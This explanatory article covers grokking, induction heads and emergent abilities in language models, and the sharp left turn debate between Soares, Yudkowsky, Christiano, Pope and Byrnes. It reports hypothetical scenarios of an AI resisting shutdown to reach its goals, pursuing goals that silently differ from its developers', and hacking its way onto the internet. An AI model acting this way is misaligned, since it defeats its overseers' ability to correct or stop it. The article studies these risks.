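# Phase transitions in AI training and the argument over sudden capability gains

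## What a sudden gain can mean, and what has been seen in training

A training program teaches a neural network by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the errors slightly smaller. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times. A language model trains on text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its average error, called the loss, usually falls smoothly during training, and it also falls smoothly when developers train larger models on more text. Particular skills can improve more abruptly. A network may fail at a task for most of its training and then master it within a short stretch, and a large model may do sums that a model a tenth of its size cannot do at all. A rapid, qualitative change of this kind in what a network has learned is called a phase transition, or phase change,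 a term from the physics of melting and boiling.

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, disagree about what these observations mean. Some fear that general capability will one day suddenly outpace the methods that keep AI safe, which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute named the "sharp left turn". Others think that abrupt jumps in test scores are little evidence about whether this will happen. They disagree partly because people use the word "sudden" for four different things.

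### Four kinds of sudden change

A sudden gain can refer to four kinds of change. The first happens over the training steps of a single run, when a skill missing from one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) appears in the next. The second appears when finished models of different sizes are compared, with each model plotted as a point against its number of parameters or the computation used to train it. The third happens over calendar time, between successive frontier models (the most capable of their day), and includes the effects of everything developers changed between releases. The fourth is a change in effect on the world, such as a new kind of product, a lost job or a successful attack.

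These can come apart in every direction, and the findings below include cases of most of them coming apart.

### Changes during one training run

The best-known example comes from very small networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic. Their main example was division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network was trained on half the entries in the table, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol, and tested on the rest. It got nearly all of the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of doing better than chance on the others until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on those then climbed, and was almost perfect close to step 1,000,000. Power, Burda and colleagues called this late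 move from memorizing to generalizing "grokking".

The published graph makes the climb look steeper than it was because its time axis is logarithmic, so the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps takes up as much room as the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the climb would fill nine tenths of the run. The long wait before the climb also depended on how much training data there was. Grokking was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries tended to rise together.

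Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then looked inside a network while it grokked. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the possible pairs. Once it had finished training they worked out its method, which turns out to be trigonometry. For a few frequencies *w*, the network represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of *wa*, a point on a circle. It adds *a* and *b* by adding angles, using identities such as

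cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

and scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. The network used five such frequencies, whose peaks reinforce one another only at the right answer.

Knowing this, they could measure how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each point in training. For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), it only memorized. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the trigonometric circuit formed while the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. That loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a training rule that penalizes large parameters, removed the memorized answers. The visible jump therefore followed about 8,000 epochs of steady progress inside the network.

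This offers limited reassurance, because Nanda and colleagues found their smooth measures only after taking apart the finished network, and they write that they have no general way to predict when a transition will happen. Their account also may not cover every case. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar, but the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, given a million steps.

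Language models are not ordinarily trained by repeating a small, closed table of examples, and the evidence that they grok is mixed. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports delayed leaps on particular groups of data at different times, but no single moment at which the whole model switches from memorizing to generalizing. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the periodic structure language models use to represent numbers, which is related to Nanda's circles, built up smoothly from the start of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes a single run in which information about sentiment became readable from the model's internal state within one 1,000-step interval, while information about syntax became readable gradually.

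There is one abrupt change that nearly all language models go through. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. They measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. Somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 nats, and there it stayed. (A nat is a unit of log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the correct 500th token gets on average about one and a half times the probability that the correct 50th token gets.)

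The models formed induction heads in the same window. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "Dursley" has appeared once, for example, the model gives "ley" a higher probability after "Durs". The change is large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for instance, would barely change it.

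Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning. One-layer models form no induction heads and never gain much in-context learning. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models gained in-context learning too, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models removed most of their in-context learning. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and with as few as 15 checkpoints per run, the timing of the change is known only roughly.

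The bump also shows that a change during training may not appear as a difference between model sizes. The plateau of about 0.4 nats was roughly the same in models of many sizes, as long as they had more than one layer. A plot of only the finished models would therefore have been flat, with no sign of the transition.

In other cases the two kinds of change are linked. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They compared five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting point. On a simple repetition task, the probability that a model gave to the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this jump varied at random from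 run to run. Larger models made it earlier on average, and all ten runs made it at each of the two largest sizes, but some small models never did before training ended. A laboratory that trains one model per size, as is usual, may then see two smaller models fail and a larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability appears at a threshold size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a sharp break between sizes can come from a gradual rise in the share of runs that succeed.

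### Changes between model sizes

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made such breaks famous. It calls an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. At those sizes, scores jumped well above chance.

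The arithmetic test belongs to BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks for language models. Two of the co-authors sorted 210 of the tasks by eye. They classed 67 as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly with size, 45 as flat because no model beat chance, and 40 as none of these. About a third of the tasks therefore showed abrupt gains. Wei's later tally, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, lists 15 of the 67 as first appearing in GPT-3's largest version, 25 in the largest version of Google's PaLM, and the rest across four other models. The sorting required judgement about what counts as near chance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that BIG-bench's creators had proposed two numerical indicators: "linearity", for steady improvement with size, and "breakthroughness", for improvement that arrives only past some critical size.

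*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth curve can look like a jump if it is steep enough. GPT-3, for example, had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The logarithmic axis is less misleading here than it was with grokking. When Wei redrew the arithmetic graph on a linear axis in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, GPT-3's spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there.

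Wei and colleagues also checked the log-likelihood of the correct answers on six of the emergent tasks. It was already improving among the small models, even though their scores were stuck near chance.

### How a smooth gain gives a sharp score

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

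| Each token right | Whole answer right | Log-likelihood of the whole answer (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | −6.9 |
| 70% | 3% | −3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | −1.1 |
| 99% | 90% | −0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70 percent is a big improvement in the model, but it raises the score by less than three points. The next twenty points of per-token accuracy raise the score by more than thirty. Someone who saw only the middle column for a series of steadily improving models would report an ability that was absent and then emerged, although the right-hand column plainly shows the early progress. Real errors are not independent, and the curve is gentler to the extent that they cluster in the same answers, but long answers with no partial credit make it steeper.

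In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a sudden capability gain to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a small part of that growth. Barak does not conclude that the sharpness is unreal, because many tasks that people care about require every step to be right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, known in the debate as the mirage paper, and argued that most reported emergence comes from the choice of score.

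### From finished models to releases and effects

A curve over model sizes is a poor guide to when a capability will appear. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and changes in architecture as possible reasons. How sudden a gain looks over calendar time also depends on which models developers choose to build. If they multiply the training computation by a hundred between releases, even a smooth curve produces a large gain from one product to the next. A steep threshold may reach the public as a series of modest steps if developers release many intermediate models. The induction bump comes perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way into training a large model, so users never use a model from before it. Any claim of a discontinuity, meaning a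 gain far larger than the earlier trend would predict, should therefore state whether the trend is over model size, training steps or calendar time.

Effects on the world are even more loosely tied to the size or suddenness of a gain. GPT-3 set records on two question-answering benchmarks without any training specific to them, and PaLM did the same on three tests of arithmetic reasoning. Wei and colleagues note that the curves behind these results were smooth and predictable, yet the results helped to turn a research field away from building one model per task and towards general-purpose models. Effects also depend on who has the ability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that one model creates different levels of risk for a novice, an expert and a state programme, because each already has some of the means to do harm and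 lacks others. A small gain in the model may therefore matter more than a large one, if the small gain supplies the last thing somebody was missing and the large one supplies only what they already had.

### The chain of inference

Three successive claims connect abrupt results in training to the fear that a sudden gain in capability will outpace safety methods.

1. The jumps are in the model and not only in the score. The induction bump is good evidence that some are, since it shows in the loss itself. For the BIG-bench tasks the ten-token example gives a reason for doubt.
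2. Jumps on single tasks add up to a jump in general capability. This does not follow from the claim before it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes both patterns side by side, with performance on specific tasks sometimes rising abruptly while general performance, as measured by loss, improves smoothly and predictably. Many small jumps at scattered times can average out to a smooth rise; they would have to coincide, or one of them would have to unlock many other skills.
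3. Alignment methods fail across that jump. The work on grokking, induction heads and BIG-bench measured what networks can do, and did not test whether any method of keeping a model safe still works after a transition.

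## What Soares and Yudkowsky argue from

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares bases the sharp left turn on human evolution and a general argument about what any strong training process will tend to produce. He cites no training curves. He mentions one finding about language models, that they handle moral dilemmas as well as other questions, but only to say that it should reassure nobody.

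### Soares's argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from Soares's forecast that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world largely on its own. The team will probably not have trained it for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

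He expects this because he thinks good capabilities form "something like an attractor well". In his view, an AI learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from very different kinds of training. One simple logical structure underlies all those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie every fact about combining bags of apples. A system trained far enough will slide towards this structure, whatever tasks it started from.

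The well does not determine what the AI is trying to achieve. Accurate thinking serves almost any goal, and Soares sees no comparable well that would pull an AI's goals towards those its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Soares works, attributes this difference to feedback. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that an AI's false beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training corrects, but that training has nothing to correct when the AI's goal agrees with the developers' goal in every case they test and differs elsewhere.

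Soares's last premise is that growing capability breaks safety training that had seemed to work. He imagines a company called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. It teaches them to pursue goals that operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well until one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still holds because it is part of thinking accurately. But the training to accept shutdown fails, because a system that can plan for almost any goal can also work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching that goal.

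A commenter under Soares's post questioned this last premise, arguing that thinking well enough to do science and pursuing goals coherently enough to resist shutdown may be separate skills, and that an AI might learn the first long before the second. The commenter compared the premise to the reasoning of someone who hears, before the industrial revolution, that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, and concludes that people who harness enormous energy will soon create enormous amounts of matter. That conclusion is wrong because even an enormous amount of energy is equivalent to very little matter. Soares's post doesn't estimate how much of one skill comes with the other.

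The idea of a well doesn't determine how fast an AI would slide into it. The slide could take an afternoon or ten years, and the AI's goals would go uncorrected either way. A sudden slide would also leave developers without warning. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that fast capability gains are likely and may simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment depends on, so developers would face most of the problems at once.

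Soares narrows the claim in two footnotes. An AI could take the sharp left turn through recursive self-improvement, designing a smarter version of itself that then does the same, but his claim does not depend on this, since humans left the other animals behind without being able to redesign their own minds. He also says that he would change his view if people gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He does not name the thresholds but hopes to recognize them when he sees them. He admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is already available, so people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late. Whether benchmark scores rise smoothly or in jumps therefore does little to test his claim.

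In an earlier statement, quoted in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* (2018), Soares says his key point is that different people will build AI systems in different ways and some new systems will improve on a far steeper curve than the old ones, not that systems will leap forward as they learn. His example is AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself. He says its designers took an earlier program apart and rebuilt it, and the rebuilt program learned much faster, though nobody claims that its own learning curve had massive discontinuities. Katja Grace, who had just written about the speed of takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it), replied that she too usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. Grokking and the induction bump happen within one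 training run, so they are not the kind of event Soares was predicting, although he does expect AIs that rewrite themselves to gain intelligence in leaps.

### Humans and chimpanzees

If the well doesn't establish how quickly capabilities would improve, the case for sudden gains needs another basis. Soares's post rests it on a single species, humans. He writes that although natural selection worked on animals continuously, humans put a sharp kink in the curves for airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. With machines, they far outdo every other animal on all three.

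Yudkowsky made the same argument at more length in an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where he commented section by section on "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects the effects of AI to build up over years. (He does not think this makes AI safe, or distant: he has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.)

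Yudkowsky starts with human brains, which evolved to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit other humans, but proved able to build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so it cannot have added very many to turn something like a chimpanzee into a human. He concludes that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a great many fields at once.

Christiano's essay argues instead that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution selected for reproduction, not usefulness. A process can improve smoothly on the measure it optimizes while changing abruptly on others. AI developers will optimize for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve smoothly.

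Yudkowsky grants that if people optimize for generality, the curve of generality should look at least somewhat different from the one evolution produced. But he thinks Christiano then goes back to assuming smoothness by default, without arguing for it. Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced humans without aiming at them, which shows that a small change with a large effect exists and that a search can come across it. He adds that the path to humans didn't go through animals that generalized 95 percent as well as humans and had 10 percent of the impact. He takes this to be a fact about how intelligence works, regardless of what evolution was rewarding.

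Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether general intelligence can be built in parts that are each useful. If it can, developers who get paid for usefulness will build those parts one after another, but if it can't, no amount of money will make that possible. The human case shows that a small change can have a huge effect on what a species can do, but not whether AI developers will reach such a change before or after they have sold many lesser ones. Language models have become useful to a very large number of people while still lacking some of what humans have, which fits Christiano's view better but doesn't fit Yudkowsky's badly. When Christiano asked him in 2021 whether ten years of economically important AI without "crazy AGI" would surprise him, Yudkowsky said only mildly.

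### What made the human leap

Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky explained why humans pulled ahead when they did. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope proposes that the mechanism was culture. In other species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans pass on part of what they learn. By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

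On this account, brains had been improving smoothly all along, but this hardly mattered because each generation started learning again from nothing. Once culture let people pass on much more of what they learned, an enormous reserve of learning became available at once. Pope argues that AI training has no such reserve, because developers put most of their computation into one large training run rather than running billions of steps of learning inside a model, deleting the results and then making one small adjustment to the design. Developers do discard earlier learning when they train each new model from scratch, but each new model uses several times as much computation as the last, so even perfect reuse of the old computation would speed things up only modestly.

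Yudkowsky expected such replies. In item 15 he predicts that readers will find reasons why the human case does not carry over to gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters. He answers that humans are the only observed case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. But a single case deserves that much weight only if its cause will be present again, and Pope disputes what the cause was. In item 22, Yudkowsky offers a rival explanation, that general intelligence has a relatively simple core which humans reached. Pope's account also has a gap, because chimpanzees learn from each other too but never got far with cumulative culture, so something in human brains must have made it possible. But if that difference was small and culture did the rest, the size of the leap reflects how much learning had previously been lost between generations, and it can't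 be used to predict what a small improvement in an AI would do.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AIs could speed up AI research, or seek out their own training data and learn from it much faster than human scientists learn. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human one, and he expects today's alignment techniques to mostly keep working through them. He lists eight such techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances will interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. To test this, he suggests picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance makes the technique work less well.

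Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who also studies the brain, agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to settle much. But Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, thinks Pope has accounted only for how people pass on ideas. Progress also requires people to sort good ideas from bad ones and keep the good ones to build on. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data or a machine to check their proofs, because they can tell, though not infallibly, whether an idea is coherent.

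Byrnes sees the sharp left turn as the arrival of AI that can do this by itself, in any field and without limit. AlphaZero did it for chess, where a built-in simulator determines who has won, and proof checkers such as Lean can do the same job in formal mathematics. Byrnes asks about fields such as military strategy, law and philosophy, which have no such checker. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he still doubts that a language model could gain this ability by training on its own conclusions, because it would lock in its mistakes and get worse over time.

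Byrnes also offers a replacement for the evolution analogy. He imagines a designer called Ev who builds the human brain 100,000 years ago, gives it drives such as a liking for sweet food, tests it in the Africa of the time and then goes away. She returns to find ice cream, contraception and video games. The drives she gave humans all still work, but in a world full of options she never considered. An AI that keeps inventing things would put its developers in her position. Byrnes acknowledges that they could watch it more closely than Ev watched humans and calls this an important difference, but he doubts that supervision will keep up.

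Byrnes thinks this version of the turn might happen in a single training run with a better learning algorithm, but he would bet on a more gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years, which he expects people to squander. His *Foom & Doom 1* still predicts that there will probably be an "extremely sharp and local takeoff", even without recursive self-improvement, once researchers find a future kind of AI that is not a language model. He guesses that taking such a system from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would need no more than 30 person-years of research.

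### Go, proteins and GPT-3

All of this is argument by analogy. The little evidence from machine learning is mostly in Yudkowsky's 2021 comments. "Takeoff Speeds" asks for historical examples of one missing ingredient producing a sudden leap. Yudkowsky's list includes nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which are also analogies, and two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo, a forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and by Yudkowsky's account it did far better than specialists expected, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Elsewhere in the comments he adds the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, where "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click".

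Item 15 of *AGI Ruin* argues from human evolution alone. AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2 appear earlier in the essay, in support of other claims. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, which passed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of self-play, to show that human ability is not a ceiling. He cites AlphaFold 2 against critics who had doubted that even a superintelligence could predict protein structures without planet-sized computers.

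Go is the best documented of the three cases. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk that Soares and Yudkowsky helped to write, reports that in about a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the best. AI moved through the range of human ability very quickly, but whether its playing strength also jumped discontinuously depends on the earlier trend, which *The Problem* does not give.

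Christiano thinks Yudkowsky significantly overestimates how large a break in the trend AlphaZero was. He would plot Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, against time or research spending. He says "pulling an AlphaGo" happens when a large laboratory takes over a problem on which a lone programmer had held the record, so that spending jumps and playing strength rises sharply as a result. But he had no plot to show. He said he did not know the history in much detail and that his claim was closer to a prediction about what the data would look like.

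Yudkowsky answered that even if the plot is smooth, it is reassuring only if nobody can outspend the rest of the field on the way to general AI as DeepMind did on Go. He doubts that this condition holds. When AlphaGo appeared, companies were spending billions on better software, yet no other team with as many people and as much hardware was trying to build a similar system. Christiano replies that the competition for general AI will involve far too much money for anyone to get so far ahead. AlphaGo is not evidence for one view over the other, because both men would expect a jump in a field as neglected as Go was.

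Yudkowsky and Christiano judged AlphaFold 2 by different measures. Yudkowsky had in mind its accuracy compared with what specialists expected. Christiano, who said he had no idea what the system was good for, guessed that its value was fairly small, and he is surprised by research that yields far more value than it cost. AlphaFold 2 could have made a jump in accuracy without a jump in value, and Yudkowsky remarks that neither version of AlphaFold had yet had much effect on the real world.

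The GPT-3 example is the most relevant to general capability, since it is the only one of the three in which many skills improved together. It is also the weakest evidence, because it is only an impression, stated in one sentence. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, a gap large enough that smooth improvement could look like a jump.

Near the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky asked how adding transformers, then the most successful recent change of architecture, would affect graphs of loss against model size. Christiano did not think the graphs would jump much. Yudkowsky replied that his view could still be right, because the technology that ends the world might produce no big jump on existing tasks but do much better on tasks that few people were testing. This is reasonable, but it means that existing benchmarks can provide little evidence for either side.

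### Thresholds since 2022

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A page in its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, answers "Probably". The main evidence is still the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have the same large-scale parts as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times bigger, with some differences in wiring, and our ancestors' brains grew in small steps. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that these small steps carried our ancestors over a threshold, as a little more uranium can tip a nuclear pile into a runaway reaction.

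Soares and Yudkowsky claim less from this than Soares did in 2022. They say that nobody knows what the human threshold was or how far AI is from a similar one. They write that communication may have been the key for humans, but they accept that language and science need not act as thresholds for AI, since AI had some knowledge of both from the start. This concession is close to Pope's objection. They suggest instead a capability overhang, in which a system already has most of the skills it needs but cannot use them fully until someone supplies a missing piece. Poor long-term memory and the inability to keep learning might be holding AI back, and once developers fix them, something may "click". This claim about AI does not depend on chimpanzees, but they offer it only as a possibility and cite no experiment.

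They also acknowledge that the available curves look smooth. The research group METR has found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. In a footnote, they concede that researchers can draw a graph after the fact that shows Go programs improving steadily before AlphaGo. They add that AlphaGo still shocked the world and that AI became "qualitatively more useful" with language models, whatever the graphs look like.

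Yudkowsky used to illustrate his expectations with a chart that placed the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, implying that an improving AI would pass from one to the other very quickly. He has since agreed that he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like the village idiot to seeming like Einstein. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano had predicted that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, which was closer to what happened.

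The supplement also relies less on thresholds than Soares's post, in which an AI's alignment fails "in the same stroke" as its capabilities leap forward. Soares and Yudkowsky write that their case does not require a leap, only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, quickly or slowly. They treat possible thresholds as a reason to act early, since very little time may be left once AI is slightly better than every human at everything.

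## Whether the jumps are in the model or in the score

In 2022 the alignment researcher Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, who led the study of the grokking network, argued on the Alignment Forum that people may be able to anticipate sudden gains. BIG-bench's creators had picked out seven tasks on which accuracy rises sharply at some model size, and had shown that the log-likelihood of the correct answer, per character, rises smoothly on the same tasks. Perez and Nanda proposed measuring dangerous tendencies such as power-seeking this way, while models are still too weak to act on them. They later clarified that the direction of such a curve might show whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when.

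One commenter defended the inference, arguing that the smooth curves are good evidence that training changes the models gradually and that the abruptness comes from how the tasks are scored. Forecasting from the curves would require further facts, such as how long the answers are, what counts as success and how much a model's preferences vary from question to question. The commenter expected that someone with those facts could predict the jumps, and suggested testing this by showing a forecaster only the small models' results and asking them to predict the large models' accuracy.

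A critic replied that when one curve is smooth and another is jagged, comparing them can't show which reflects what the model learned. The induction bump is a real change inside a network but barely shows in the overall loss, so a smooth loss can't rule out abrupt learning. But the bump is faint only because the overall loss averages over so much text. On the passages where induction helps, log-likelihood and accuracy improve together. The defender pointed out that BIG-bench's creators measured both on the same questions, so averaging over other text could not hide an abrupt gain there. The defender conceded that a gradual change might be the sum of many tiny jumps, and that on some tasks, such as deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones (parity), a network makes progress that its perplexity doesn't reflect.

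The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Perez and Nanda showed smooth log-likelihood curves for tasks on which accuracy jumped, but none for tasks on which it stayed flat. If those curves are smooth too, a smooth curve would not help anyone predict a jump. Another commenter pointed to the data of Wei and colleagues, in which the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect answers rose together and did not separate until slightly past 10²² operations (additions and multiplications) in training. A rising log-likelihood for some frightening behaviour could therefore mean only that the model is getting better at writing coherent text.

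Nanda added that he still expected phase changes to be a big deal. He considered his grokking work compelling evidence that they happen when a network forms a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out one computation. He did not know whether something as sophisticated as deception would depend on one circuit or many.

### The mirage paper

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* gives the defender's idea a mathematical form. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token of (*c*/*N*)ᵃ, where *c* and *a* are positive constants. The probability it gives to each correct token is then

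*p* = exp(−(*c*/*N*)ᵃ),

which rises smoothly as *N* grows. If all *L* tokens of an answer must be right, the expected score is about *p*ᴸ, which gives the sharp rise of the ten-token example. The expected number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls gradually.

On multiple-choice questions, a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so a tiny shift in probability can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities because it measures the squared gap between them and the correct answer.

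Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested this on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through its public interface, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, the ability to give four- and five-digit answers seemed to emerge. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions, because a model that gets one problem in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. On the larger test, every size beat chance, even under exact match.

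Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that emergence on BIG-bench had been reported under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scores, and that two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92 percent of the cases. LaMDA's Brier score did not jump on tasks where its multiple-choice grade had. They also deliberately produced jumps in vision models. Small networks that compress and rebuild photographs do so with steadily less error as they grow, but an "ability" to rebuild images emerged when Schaeffer and his colleagues counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff.

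The vision experiments show that a score can create a jump, but they don't establish that this happened in language models. The 92 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because exact match and multiple choice are two of the most common ways to mark any test, and many tasks that improve smoothly use them too. Rescoring the same models is better evidence, but the arithmetic curves pass through only four points, so a jump could easily fall between them.

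Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's mirage paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and its title is better known than its claim. They write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. They also predicted how a graph would change if they changed the scoring method, but did not attempt the harder task of forecasting a large model's score from the results of small models.

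### Partial credit and prediction

Matthew Barnett posted a link to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* on LessWrong on May 2, 2023, and the discussion under it continued for years. One commenter objected that accuracy is the natural measure, because people chose it before they knew the results and nobody designed a BIG-bench task to display emergence. The commenter argued that people adopted edit distance over tokens afterwards, to explain away jumps that everyone had already seen.

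In reply, one commenter defended partial credit as an obvious idea that people might well have had without hearing of emergence. Teachers may avoid it, the commenter suggested, because careful marking takes a lot of work and they can't see the probabilities a student gave to each answer. The commenter also predicted that if researchers kept using edit distance and the Brier score, progress on most benchmarks would continue to look continuous. Two and a half years after the mirage paper, someone asked what anyone had successfully predicted with these measures since. This person added that anyone can redraw a rising curve as a straight line after seeing it, which doesn't show whether anyone could have forecast it.

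Commenters also disagreed about whether a smooth curve helps predict what a model can do. One quoted the writer Gwern, who had imagined asking a forecaster how low a language model's perplexity must fall before the model can hack computers and escape onto the internet. The imagined forecaster doesn't know, and can only offer to extend the curve. Someone replied that with a good benchmark for hacking, and the right adjustment to its scoring, people could predict the scale at which models reach any given level of performance. The first commenter had not seen anybody do this, and remembered benchmarks that were not smooth or that stopped tracking performance on the real task at an unexpected time.

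Both were asking whether there would be warning, which is a separate question from the shape of the curve. Another comment compared the claim that models will suddenly be able to hack at 10²⁸ training operations with the claim that they will suddenly gain that ability at some unknown level. The change is equally abrupt in both cases, but the commenter found the second far more worrying.

Wei, who had catalogued the emergent abilities, replied to the mirage argument in 2023 that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and he saw little use in giving 37 more credit than −2.591. He agreed that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models that used less than a thousandth of its computation, but Wei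 wrote that other behaviours were unpredictable even from models that used half.

He also gave two cases that do not fit the mirage account. On a BIG-bench task about transliteration and the phonetic alphabet, the log-likelihood has a large kink. In the other, several scores that give partial credit jump at the same model size. The choice of metric can't explain a kink in the log-likelihood, though with so few model sizes, a steep, smooth rise could look like one.

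### Forecasts from smaller models

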